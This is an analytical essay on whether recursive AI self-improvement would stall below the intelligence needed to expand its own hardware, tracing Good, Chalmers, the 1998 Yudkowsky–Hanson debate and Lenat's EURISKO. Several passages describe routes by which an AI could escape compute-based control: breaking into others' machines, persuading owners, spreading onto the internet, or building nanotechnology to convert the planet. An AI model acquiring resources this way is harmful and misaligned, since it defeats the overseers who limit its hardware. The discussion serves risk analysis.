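# Whether self-improvement can stall because a system is not intelligent enough to expand its own hardware

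## What it would mean for self-improvement to stall on fixed hardware

In recursive self-improvement, each version of an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to make a better next version. Some improvements are changes to software, such as better algorithms and training methods. Others need more computers, or faster ones. A system that works only on its software might reach the limit of what better software can do on its existing machines before it is capable enough to design, build or buy more. It would then stop improving until somebody else added computing power. Writers on AI have argued since the 1990s about whether this could happen and, if so, how much a system would improve first.

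### Good's argument and the step it takes for granted

The classic account of machines designing ever better machines is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would need to invent only the first ultraintelligent machine, because such machines would design all the later ones.

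Even if one machine can design a better one, the better one may not be able to do the same. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this repetition implicit. David Chalmers had already made it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010) by rewriting the argument as a mathematical induction: if a machine is significantly more intelligent than its maker, it will make another that is significantly more intelligent than itself. The induction works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and thought it was the most promising place to attack the argument. The argument could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if the gains shrink. For example, a 10% increase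 in intelligence might yield a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that halving continued forever, every machine would be better than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than whoever started the series.

Good's argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as a feedback process that may run through AI systems, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), weak forms of this process, with people still involved, arguably exist already. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences goes further and treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research organisation, including its laboratories and computers.

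The question of a stall needs a narrower boundary around the "self" that improves, with the AI system on one side and the people who own, supply and house its computers on the other. The wider boundary is sensible for most purposes, but it makes the people who order the chips part of the "self". Every purchase of chips would then be self-improvement, and the question of a stall would hardly arise.

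### Software improvement and hardware expansion

In his famous passage, Good wrote of machines without distinguishing the program from the computer that runs it. If we distinguish them, a system can get better either by improving its program or by running on a better computer.

Software improvement is any gain in ability on a fixed amount of computing hardware. Ord gives an early example from 2022, when researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks multiply in large numbers. A more efficient method lets the same chips do more work. Hardware expansion is any increase in the amount of computing available, whether from designing better chips, making more of them, or buying or renting them. For example, a company can expand its system's hardware by renting a second data centre, with no change to the software.

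Software and hardware improve at very different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training, and the main delay is the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and factories need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, each of which takes years. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first and the factory work last. A software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress driven by the software loop alone, could therefore begin while people still did nearly all the work of making chips. This ordering makes a stall conceivable, because a system might have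 to rely on software gains alone for a time.

Some authors define the terms differently. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does not count buying extra memory as recursive self-improvement, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, though engineering a faster kind of memory would count. For the question of a stall, both are hardware expansion, because either one gives the system more computing power.

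### The ceiling and the threshold

A system's compute budget is the hardware it has available for both running and experimenting. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes how current systems improve by generating their own training examples, selecting the good ones, training on them and testing the result. Every round repeats all of this computation. Improvement matters most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, but most attempts at those tasks fail, so each usable example takes more compute to produce.

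Efficiency is how much intelligence the software gets out of each unit of compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used nearly this definition in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where the compute budget goes by the name of "power". A gain in efficiency can make a system cleverer, or it can let the same hardware run more copies of it. Much recent modelling tracks the second effect, and Ord writes it as

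$$L = C \times A$$

where $C$ is compute, $A$ is efficiency and $L$ is the total amount of AI labour. Doubling efficiency on fixed hardware doubles the workforce. Ord warns that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour and not, strictly, one of intelligence. A thousand extra copies of a mediocre chip designer may or may not add up to a good one.

Intelligence has no agreed measure, so the word here means the ability to improve software and to design or obtain hardware, the tasks that matter to the argument. Chalmers showed that the explosion argument still works if intelligence is replaced with any ability that grows along with the power to create systems that have it. But treating the two kinds of task as a single ability is a risky simplification. A system might become very good at writing code while remaining very bad at the physics of chip manufacture, and such unevenness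 would make a stall more likely.

The software ceiling is the highest intelligence that a system can reach by improving its own software on a given compute budget. The hardware threshold is the lowest intelligence at which the system can bring about its next hardware expansion. Neither term is standard, but the literature describes these ideas in other words. Yudkowsky wrote of trajectories that "bottleneck". Ord lists several kinds of ceiling on an intelligence explosion, including the best that a given family of algorithms can do with a given amount of compute, and earlier limits that come from flaws in the starting system.

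Write $S(C)$ for the software ceiling on a compute budget $C$, and $H(C)$ for the hardware threshold from that same starting point. Self-improvement stalls when

$$S(C) < H(C).$$

Suppose a system starts at 100 on an invented scale, with a ceiling of 130 and a threshold of 150. It improves its software until it reaches 130, then stalls 20 points short of being able to expand its hardware. If the threshold were 120, the system would pass it, expand its hardware and gain a higher ceiling. It would then face a new threshold for the next expansion, which might be harder to meet because the cheapest hardware is usually acquired first. The assumption that Chalmers found in Good's argument therefore recurs at every stage, here as a comparison between the ceiling and the threshold, neither of which anyone has measured.

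### A stop, a slowdown and a pause

People who say that self-improvement would "run out of steam" may mean any of three things. One is a stop, in which the system reaches its software ceiling below the hardware threshold, nobody adds hardware, and its intelligence stops increasing.

In a slowdown, each gain is smaller or slower than the last, but the gains never end. Whether a slowdown amounts to a stop depends on how quickly the gains shrink. With gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, a system can never improve by more than about 21%, and if the hardware threshold is above that level, the system has in practice stalled. If the gains instead shrink as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the hundredth version gaining a tenth of one percent, improvement has no upper limit. The system doubles its starting intelligence after about 600 versions and eventually passes any threshold, though perhaps not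 soon enough to matter. The first few steps of the two series are almost the same, which is one reason why it may be impossible to tell from early data which course a self-improving system is on. Growth models differ on whether improvement has a limit partly because their builders choose different equations.

A stall is a pause rather than a stop if outsiders later add hardware, which raises the ceiling and lets software improvement resume. Before then, nothing inside the system distinguishes the two. In the invented example, the owners might double the system's computers and raise its ceiling from 130 to 160. The system could then climb past 150 and arrange the next expansion itself.

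In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software progress is fast until it has multiplied effective compute about a thousandfold. It then slows, and the feedback loops through chip design and chip factories take over later and start slowly. Burtsev models a similar case, in which software requires more computing power than data centres can supply. In one illustration, the requirement rises a hundredfold between human-level and far superhuman AI, while supply grows by about a quarter each year. If supply is only just sufficient at the start, it takes around two decades to meet the higher requirement. Hardware repeatedly delays the system in this model but never quite halts it, because supply grows whatever the system does.

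Self-improvement could stall for reasons other than a shortage of hardware. *From AGI to ASI* singles out the lack of any reliable way to score work that is better than its judges can produce. Without such a score, a system could not tell its good changes from its bad ones, and it might stall even with plenty of unused hardware. The stalls at issue here are those that extra hardware would end.

### Designing hardware and obtaining it

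The hardware threshold depends heavily on what counts as causing an expansion. Designing a chip better than the best on the market is among the hardest engineering tasks, and the design must then be manufactured in factories that depend on specialised machines from several countries. Obtaining existing chips takes quite different abilities. A system could earn money to rent computers, persuade its owners to buy some, or break into other people's machines. Yampolskiy reports an argument by J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to sell useful work and spend the proceeds on hardware than to improve itself directly, since it could not compete with a firm like Intel.

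A system might therefore be far below the level of intelligence needed to design hardware but already above the level needed to obtain it. The threshold for expanding its hardware is the lower of the two, provided the easier route is open. Laws, locked accounts, a lack of sellers, or owners who monitor the system can each block that route. Chalmers noticed a similar ambiguity in the notion of ability. When a system lacks resources, one can say that it has the capacity to build a successor but cannot exercise it, which attributes a stall to its circumstances. One can also say that it never had the capacity, which attributes the stall to its intelligence.

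An important borderline case in practice is a company that buys more chips because its AI sells well. The system did not plan or request the purchase, but its abilities caused it. The hardware threshold is very low if this counts as the system expanding its own hardware; otherwise, the same events are a pause in self-improvement that outsiders ended.

### Why the question matters for catastrophic risk

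Good made his claim about the last invention on the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, according to an article in Gizmodo. Ord gives several reasons to fear that rapid self-improvement would make control harder. AI abilities might grow faster than safety research and the public's capacity to respond. A single system with the wrong aims could corrupt all of its successors. Larger jumps between successive models would leave society no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals might also gain a decisive lead.

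If a stall is likely, a government or company that controls the hardware could hold a self-improving system at a given level by refusing it more chips, and people would have to decide whether to allow each expansion. If a stall is unlikely, a fixed compute budget is weak protection, because the system might keep improving on the chips regulators monitor until it could acquire others that they don't.

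Whether self-improvement stalls on fixed hardware also affects who holds power. Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion would be controlled by the owners of existing chips and algorithms, who would most likely be in the United States and possibly be a single company. Progress that needed better chips would also give influence to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and progress that needed new factories would spread influence across many more countries.

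A stall would not by itself make a system safe. A system could stall below the hardware threshold and still be able to carry out a devastating cyberattack. So it matters how high the software ceiling is, as well as whether it is below the threshold.

There are three main views on whether self-improvement would stall. The first is that software gains run out before a system can expand its own hardware. The second is that these gains make the system capable enough to do so. The third is that people and firms will keep supplying hardware for their own reasons, so any stall is temporary. The main points of disagreement are whether shrinking gains stop growth or only slow it, how much improvement fixed hardware still allows, and how capable a system must be to obtain more hardware.

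## The 1998 argument about power, efficiency and intelligence

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the "singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's name for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would bring, and thirteen did. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the debate then moved for two weeks to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Max More, expected people to build human-level AI eventually but doubted that drastically more intelligent systems would immediately follow. Yudkowsky answered on 7 September with extracts from *Singularity Analysis* and spent the rest of the month defending them, mostly against Hanson. The two men worked out the conditions under which a self-improving system would stall, although Yudkowsky did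 not expect those conditions to last long.

They argued about a "seed AI", a program that people would develop until it could take over its own improvement. Nobody had built one, and Yudkowsky was reasoning from his own design, which he had described on a long web page called *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

### The three quantities

Power is the compute budget, and Yudkowsky suggested treating efficiency as a function that gives the intelligence achievable at each level of power. In the mailing-list posts he usually wrote "optimization" instead of "efficiency", meaning the speed and size of the code. In a post of 24 September, he counted one system as more optimized than another if it found the same solution in the same time with half the processing power or memory.

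Yudkowsky admitted in the same post that intelligence has no good definition, and narrowed it to two testable abilities: writing code and inventing "fast infrastructure", by which he meant any technology that could produce enormous computing power quickly. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of machines molecule by molecule.

Making a program's code faster does not by itself make the program more intelligent. An optimizing compiler, for instance, makes other programs faster. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler, but one that applies only the same optimizations, so running it on itself again achieves little. Yudkowsky used this example on 27 September to argue that optimization matters to a self-improving system only insofar as it frees computing power for more intelligence.

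### The equations

It was Hanson who put the argument into equations, in an attempt to find out what Yudkowsky meant. Let $P$ be power, $O$ optimization and $I$ intelligence, and let a prime mark stand for a rate of change. Hanson wrote, on 24 September:

$$P' = A(P,O,I), \qquad O' = B(P,O,I), \qquad I' = C(P,O,I)$$

$A$ is how fast the system would add computing power if it worked on nothing else, and $B$ and $C$ are the corresponding rates for optimization and intelligence. Each rate depends on the system's current computing power, optimization and intelligence, so improving the code and improving intelligence could each speed up the other.

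"Exactly," Yudkowsky replied. The system bottlenecks when all three rates are zero, because it then cannot redesign its chips, speed up its existing abilities or invent new ones. However, he preferred to set $A$ to zero until the system was a competent researcher in chip technology. A less intelligent system might be able to design some sort of chip, which would otherwise make $A$ greater than zero, but a chip slower than the ones people already make would not help. Under this definition, $A$ rises above zero at the hardware threshold described in the previous section. Yudkowsky expected power to stay constant until late in the process, or to grow only at the pace that human engineers set, which he took to be a doubling every eighteen months.

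If power is constant, the system depends on $B$ and $C$. To keep things simple, Yudkowsky also held optimization constant and wrote the successive gains in intelligence as a series:

$$I'_1 = C(P,O,I), \quad I'_2 = C(P,O,I+I'_1), \quad I'_3 = C(P,O,I+I'_1+I'_2), \ \ldots$$

The system uses its intelligence to make a gain, then uses its increased intelligence to make another. Yudkowsky presumed that these gains add up to a finite total, and called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. So he accepted that software improvement has a ceiling, but disagreed with the sceptics about how high it is. He imagined a system raising its intelligence until it got stuck, then optimizing its code until it got stuck, then returning to intelligence. The system stalls, in what he called a "triple bottleneck", if both kinds of progress stop together while $A$ is still zero.

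A day later he proposed a different form of the equations. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Professional intuitions*, replaced $A$, $B$ and $C$ with a single function:

$$P' = I(P,O), \qquad O' = I(P,O), \qquad I' = I(P,O)$$

Here intelligence is the process that turns computing power and code into improvements of every kind, rather than one input among several. The change of notation matters for a stall because Hanson's three functions allow a system to be excellent at programming and hopeless at chips, with $C$ large and $A$ zero. A single function makes that combination hard to express, since whatever makes the system good at one kind of improvement makes it good at the others. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for the single function and expected Hanson to find it unconvincing.

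### The Transcend Point

A gain in intelligence helps the system improve its code, and better code gives it another gain in intelligence. *Singularity Analysis* defines the Transcend Point as the level at which the second gain is at least as large as the first, or otherwise large enough to keep the process going. Below this level, the gains shrink toward zero. The Singularity Point comes later, when a gain in intelligence brings more computing power as well as more efficient code. A system between the two points gains intelligence only by improving its software.

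Yudkowsky guessed that a system would reach the Transcend Point when it understood its own architecture, meaning the overall design of its program. That understanding would let it add abilities or design a better AI, rather than only make its existing routines faster. He cited EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that applied rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. EURISKO could not program itself to work in new domains, and Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would probably get stuck at the same point. EURISKO is good evidence that a self-improving program can stop improving, but weak evidence that fixed hardware would cause it to stall, because faster computers would not have given EURISKO the ability it lacked.

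Yudkowsky treated computing power as a second obstacle. He thought the Transcend Point almost certainly requires some minimum amount of it. A superintelligence might be able to write a program that could start a singularity on a Mac Plus, a home computer of the 1980s, but he doubted that any human or seed AI could. He also thought the right limit on computing power could create a bottleneck at almost any point, perhaps even for a system already more intelligent than people.

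A system has more room to improve if its makers wrote it inefficiently. Programmers might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to produce a crude AI. If the AI then makes its code as efficient as the brain, its original intelligence occupies only 1% of the hardware, and the other 99% is free for new abilities. More skilful programmers might get human-level ability from a tenth of the brain's computing power. Their AI would have little waste to eliminate, and if it could not write better code than they did, it would stay at the human level. Yudkowsky thought it could remain there for years while available computing power doubled two or three times, though for no more than ten years. At one doubling every eighteen months, ten years would give it about a hundred times as much computing power. In this scenario the AI starts improving again only after the human computer industry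 has built faster hardware.

Yudkowsky considered whether a stuck system could get past an obstacle without new hardware by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, trading time for power. If this works, the software ceiling depends on how long the system can run as well as on its compute budget. He thought it might fail if the obstacle lay deep in the architecture.

More's doubt suggested that the ceiling might be at the human level. People all have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps every thinking system gets stuck there. Yudkowsky took this seriously but answered that brains do not redesign themselves. Genes specify the brain's architecture, and a person who becomes cleverer does not rewrite their genes. The human level is therefore poor evidence of where self-improvement would stop, though it may be where evolution did.

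### Achievable and sufficient intelligence

In *Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky reduced his case to a comparison between two levels of intelligence. The "achievable" level is where a seed AI ends up after improving itself on hardware that performs about ten trillion ($10^{13}$) operations per second. The "sufficient" level is what it takes to develop the kind of nanotechnology the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*. Yudkowsky believed that the achievable level was probably at least as high as the sufficient one, or $S(10^{13}) \geq H(10^{13})$ in the notation of the previous section. If so, the system would develop nanotechnology and could use it to turn the planet into a computer.

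Yudkowsky put no numbers on how much intelligence was sufficient or how much was achievable. His standard for sufficient intelligence was Wili Wachendon, a prodigy in Vinge's fiction with a headband that links him to a computer. He imagined a system that starts with code of human quality and the ability to design architectures. Its code would become far better than human, and its intelligence would end up somewhere between Wachendon's and that of a "Power", one of Vinge's godlike beings, though he said he did not know where. The bottom of that range is about the level he considered sufficient, so his own estimate left almost no margin if the system ended up there.

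The comparison also assumes that only intelligence is missing. In a post of 17 September, Yudkowsky argued that vastly more powerful computers were already conceivable, and that the only theoretical barrier was not being intelligent enough to solve problems in physics, molecular engineering and protein folding. Taking Drexler's word for it, he supposed that once somebody had solved a set of research problems, standard laboratory equipment could produce the first self-copying machine. If that is right, a system needs only enough intelligence to cross the hardware threshold. But if the work also takes years of experiments, or factories and money, a system could be intelligent enough to invent the new hardware and still not have it.

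On the other hand, Yudkowsky may have set the threshold too high by concentrating on inventing hardware. *Singularity Analysis* mentions that a system which understood its own architecture could spread onto the internet, but Yudkowsky counted the internet's computers as part of the power available from the beginning. Under the definition used here, taking them over would be a hardware expansion, and it might require far less intelligence than developing nanotechnology.

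### The argument for a stall

With the pieces in one place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system improves its own software on a fixed compute budget.
2. On that budget, its software improvements can raise its intelligence only to a certain ceiling.
3. It can bring about a hardware expansion only if its intelligence reaches a certain threshold.
4. The ceiling is below the threshold.
5. Therefore the system will reach a point where it can improve neither its software nor its hardware, and it will stay there until somebody else intervenes.

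The conclusion follows from the premises. Yudkowsky accepted that there is both a ceiling and a threshold, and gave reasons to think the ceiling would be higher. He also allowed that outsiders could add computing power, or that programmers could rewrite the software and run it again, which he thought the builders of a seed AI would do many times. Only the first kind of intervention shows that the system was short of hardware. If new code alone gets the system improving again, its old ceiling reflected its own limitations as a programmer as well as the limits of the machine.

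### A worked example

The numbers below are invented only to show how the ceiling and the threshold interact. In this example, intelligence equals efficiency times compute. The system starts with an efficiency of 1 and 100 units of compute, so its intelligence is 100. The first round of software improvement raises its efficiency by 40%, the second by 20%, the third by 10%, and so on, halving each time, and these gains compound. The table shows the system's intelligence after each round on the original hardware, on 25% more hardware, and on twice as much.

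| Software round | Gain | Compute 100 | Compute 125 | Compute 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| 1 | 40% | 140 | 175 | 280 |
| 2 | 20% | 168 | 210 | 336 |
| 3 | 10% | 185 | 231 | 370 |
| 4 | 5% | 194 | 243 | 388 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 199 | 249 | 398 |
| 6 | 1.25% | 201 | 252 | 403 |
| Ceiling | – | 204 | 255 | 408 |

On the original hardware, the system's intelligence cannot rise above about 204. If it needs an intelligence of 180 to obtain more hardware, it reaches that level in round three and does not stall, but if it needs 250, it stalls first.

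Suppose a system needs an intelligence of 250 to expand its own hardware, but is stuck just below its ceiling of 204. Its owners then buy 25% more hardware for reasons of their own. The ceiling rises to about 255, and because the system keeps the efficiency it has already gained, its intelligence passes 250 as soon as it starts using the new machines. It can then arrange the next expansion itself, so a fairly small purchase has ended a stall that would otherwise have been permanent.

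Now suppose that the threshold was 180. The system passes it and doubles its hardware, which raises its ceiling to about 408. But the cheap and easy hardware is gone, and the next expansion requires an intelligence of 500. The system stalls again, at twice the level it could have reached on its original hardware, because the threshold rose faster than the ceiling. To avoid this, the first expansion would have had to multiply its hardware by about 2.45 instead of 2. A system that completes one expansion can therefore still fail at the next if the first one added too little hardware.

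The result in the example depends on two assumptions. The first is that doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence. If intelligence grew only with the square root of compute, 25% more hardware would raise the ceiling from 204 to about 228, and the system would still be stuck below 250. To reach 250, the owners would have to buy about 50% more hardware instead of 25%. The second assumption is that new hardware does not lead to new software improvements. It might well do so, since a system with more computers can run more experiments, and the ceiling after doubling would then be higher than 408.

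### Hanson's objections

Hanson argued against explosive growth without claiming that growth would stall. On 8 September, he asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions were based on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. Humanity had become far more capable over the past hundred thousand years, he argued, but people had tended to make the easy improvements first, which offset the advantage of being smarter. Whole economies had improved together, with no single creature improving itself in isolation. Large, easy gains had been rare, and most growth had come from many small ones. Hanson saw no reason why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of large, easy gains when nothing before it had.

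Hanson later turned the point about easy gains into a small model. The AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10% better. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea more quickly. But it starts with the most promising ideas, so it later has to test more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort to carry out. If it becomes twice as fast but has to do twice as much work for each success, it improves no faster than before. Hanson asked why its abilities should grow faster than its problems get harder, since this had not happened with computer hardware.

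The two men also drew opposite lessons from EURISKO. Yudkowsky regarded it as one of a handful of big insights that accounted for most progress in AI. Hanson replied that, if so, all the insights would fit on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat himself had concluded that the field had already made most of its big gains and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc, Lenat's project to collect them, had not met any of its major goals.

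Some of Hanson's objections make a stall more likely, and others make it less likely. If easy gains come first, a stall is more likely because the software ceiling is lower or takes longer to reach. If growth is social, a system working alone will struggle, but one that is part of an economy will receive hardware from other people even if it cannot obtain any itself. If progress consists of many small steps from many sources, it will probably not stop all at once. Together, the objections suggest gradual improvement with plenty of outside help, and count against both a sudden explosion and a complete stop.

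### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied within hours that a seed AI would advance through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks" and would improve slowly only if people intervened or added computing power. He thought Hanson's comparisons failed because none of them involved a mind that improves itself. Human beings, for example, did not improve the evolutionary process that improved them. Because a seed AI improves itself, each gain changes the rate of later gains. Hanson objected that cultures do change themselves, by choosing what to teach the young, and that their history includes sharp changes in the rate of growth but no sudden leaps in its level.

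Yudkowsky explained the bottlenecks by arguing that a system cannot use the same trick twice. He compared trying to do so to an old joke about compressing all of Usenet, then the main network of online discussion groups, to a single byte by repeatedly running the compression program on its own output. After a small gain, the system is much the same as before and has already used its best method, so the next gain is probably zero. After a large gain, it can redesign itself and find methods that were previously beyond it. Yudkowsky therefore expected large steps to continue up to superintelligence or to stop at some point on the way. He thought slow and steady progress would be a coincidence, because a computer's natural speed is unrelated to human timescales and a run of improvements would be likely to finish within hours or take centuries.

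Yudkowsky also argued that human progress looks steady because societies contain people of many different abilities. No breakthrough builds on itself for long, because geniuses have only a few great insights and then grow old, but another genius eventually arrives to clear any bottleneck. He asked Hanson to imagine that all physicists had exactly the same ability. None of them would discover Newton's theory of gravity until they were all as able as Newton, and they would then stay at that level until they were all as able as Einstein. He thought of an AI as a single mind with one level of ability, like these physicists, though he admitted that this was not strictly true.

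The same post contains his clearest illustration of a stall. Each rung of a ladder lengthens a climber's arms, quickly at first and then by less and less. A climber who cannot reach the next rung on the first try is unlikely to reach it on the second, and after four failures will almost certainly fail on the sixteenth try. The climber is then stuck until a person helps.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that a system of a given intelligence would work through its list of ideas more and more slowly, but he thought Hanson had left out that a more intelligent system can write a new list. If it cannot, Yudkowsky wrote, its intelligence has not increased enough and it has bottlenecked. Hanson accepted that more intelligent systems can find new ideas, but pointed out that scientists, firms and economies also do this as they improve, and that it has rarely produced faster-than-exponential growth. On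 28 September he asked for an argument that AI would be different, and added that the two of them seemed to be going in circles.

In December Billy Brown, another member of the list, raised a problem for both of them in *RE: Challenge of Design Complexity* (Brown, 1998). He argued that a system which has made itself 1% more intelligent has learned nothing about how hard the next 1% will be. The next step could be 10% harder or no harder, and the only way to find out is to try it. He did predict that a system which keeps improving a single narrow ability will get diminishing returns, because its other abilities cannot cope with the increasingly complex design. It then has to wait for them to catch up. If so, uneven abilities alone could stall a system long before it reached the limits of its hardware.

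### Must a self-improving process sustain itself or halt?

Yudkowsky's case for snaps and bottlenecks depends on the claim that each gain in intelligence either produces enough further gain to keep the process going or does not. This is true of any process, since every process either continues or stops, and it implies nothing about speed. To establish snaps and bottlenecks, Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that a process that continues will accelerate, and that one that does not accelerate will soon stop.

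That stronger claim is true in a simple case. If every gain is a fixed multiple of the gain before it, a multiple greater than one gives runaway growth, and a multiple less than one gives a finite total. Only a multiple of exactly one gives steady progress, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But the multiple need not stay fixed. In Hanson's model it depends on how fast the system's ability grows compared with the difficulty of its problems. A system whose gains shrank as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, like the one in the previous section, would keep improving without runaway growth.

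Hanson made the same objection in terms of the function $C$, which gives the rate at which intelligence improves. Growth is slower than exponential if $C$ rises less than proportionally with intelligence, and faster than exponential if $C$ rises more than proportionally, though in that case it may be very slow for a long time first. Hanson asked why the second kind of function was more realistic, and Yudkowsky never gave a mathematical reason. Yudkowsky had offered an equation whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time, but Hanson replied that even then, substantial growth could take centuries if the constants were small. Yudkowsky had already said that he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following the equation he used to describe self-improvement. His confidence came from imagining how his own design, which nobody had built, would behave.

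The claim that a process must either sustain itself or halt is therefore unproven, and it is false as a general rule about growth. It could still be true of particular systems. A program with only a few tricks may well use them up and stop, and Yudkowsky cited EURISKO as a program that levelled off after an initial spurt of ideas. A large research effort with many lines of work is more likely to slow down without stopping.

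This weakens the arguments for both a stall and an explosion. If self-improvement halts whenever it fails to sustain itself, a system that runs out of large gains just below the hardware threshold will stay there until it gets help. If small gains continue, the system may eventually pass the threshold by itself, and the important question becomes how long that takes. Hanson had asked for rates from the start, telling Yudkowsky on 18 September that a technical argument would need precise meanings for "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". The 1998 posts do not contain these definitions, but Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which proposes that each side write down its assumed returns on investment as curves and check them against history.

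## The view that software gains run out before a system can expand its hardware

Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from EURISKO, and later sceptics have returned to it. These sceptics think that a system working only on its own software would use up the available gains before it was intelligent enough to get more computers. They offer evidence and proofs that software improvement has a ceiling, but they say much less about whether that ceiling is below the level of intelligence needed to expand hardware. A stall requires both, so most of their arguments, even if sound, are not enough to show that a system would stall.

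### The bootstrap fallacy

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand. He proposed instead to program something like the mind of a child and then teach it. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) reviews half a century of attempts to do this. Each learning system improved for a while and then "ran out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit and called the contrary belief the bootstrap fallacy.

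Hall agrees that this was true of the systems people had built, but asks whether it is true of every possible system. Hall calls the hypothetical level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality". This differs from human-level intelligence, because a person might build an equally intelligent AI, and that AI might build another, without any of them producing something better.

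Universality is also different from speed. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, computers of the same price would run it a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It could then read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but it still could not learn anything beyond it at the slower speed.

### How AM and EURISKO ran out of steam

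The sceptics' favourite examples are Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, which Hall thinks came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. AM, from 1976, did simple research in mathematics. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, it started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory and 250 rules of thumb for deciding what to investigate. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, as well as the theorem that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes.

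After this fast start, AM made fewer and fewer discoveries. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of both programs, traces the failure to the way AM made new concepts. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM invented concepts by altering these programs. Replacing "set" with "list", for example, gave it lists of lists. Such changes often produced useful concepts, because Lisp suits mathematics so well that many important ideas take only a line or two to write. But AM built its later concepts out of its earlier ones, and the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Small changes to code that long rarely produce anything sensible, so the success rate fell.

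AM also had no way to invent good rules of thumb for the new fields it had opened up. Lenat and Brown call this AM's ultimate limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Lenat designed EURISKO to discover rules as well as concepts. At first he let the rules operate on one another, as AM's rules had operated on mathematics, and the results were terrible. Many of the rules ran to more than a page of code, so from the outset they had the same problem as AM's late concepts. Over six years Lenat divided the rules into dozens of small labelled parts and cut the average piece of code from sixty lines to three. EURISKO then began to find valuable rules. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found eleven useful rules, though no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

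EURISKO did worse at improving its own control program, the part that chose what to do next. Lenat had stored this program in a form that EURISKO could edit, but every attempt to do so produced bugs, which he blamed on EURISKO's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Its most famous success, designing the fleet that won a space-battle game tournament in 1981, also depended on a person. Lenat ran EURISKO on the game for some 1,300 hours, but he went through the results every morning to delete bad rules and reward good ones, and he took 60% of the credit. Haase (1987), working at MIT, wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but no generation of automated mathematicians ever appeared.

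Neither program seems to have stalled for lack of hardware. Lenat listed four things that would have helped AM: new ways of altering concepts, better rules for choosing alterations, a more compact language and a human partner. He did not list a faster computer, which would have helped very little with this kind of search. If each extra line in a definition multiplies the number of possible definitions by ten, a program with ten times the computing power can search definitions only one line longer. A better language for writing rules did help in the end, and that is a software improvement. Lenat made most of it himself, although EURISKO learned to add new kinds of parts to the language.

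In Lenat's account, EURISKO found useful ideas about hardware even though it could not edit its own control code without breaking it, which counts against a stall. Its two best subjects were the battle game and the design of three-dimensional computer chips, on which it spent more than ten thousand hours. About one in 500 of the plausible devices it examined was interesting. A clever component is far from a working computer, but the example shows that a system can contribute to hardware design before it is good at improving its own software.

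### Chimpanzees and inductive bias

Hall gives two more general arguments on the sceptics' behalf. One is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it, because the necessary concepts are beyond them. The other is that human learning has similar limits. Children acquire language in well-defined phases that end, and nobody has ever undergone runaway self-improvement. On this view, since no known mind is universal, believers must show how one could be.

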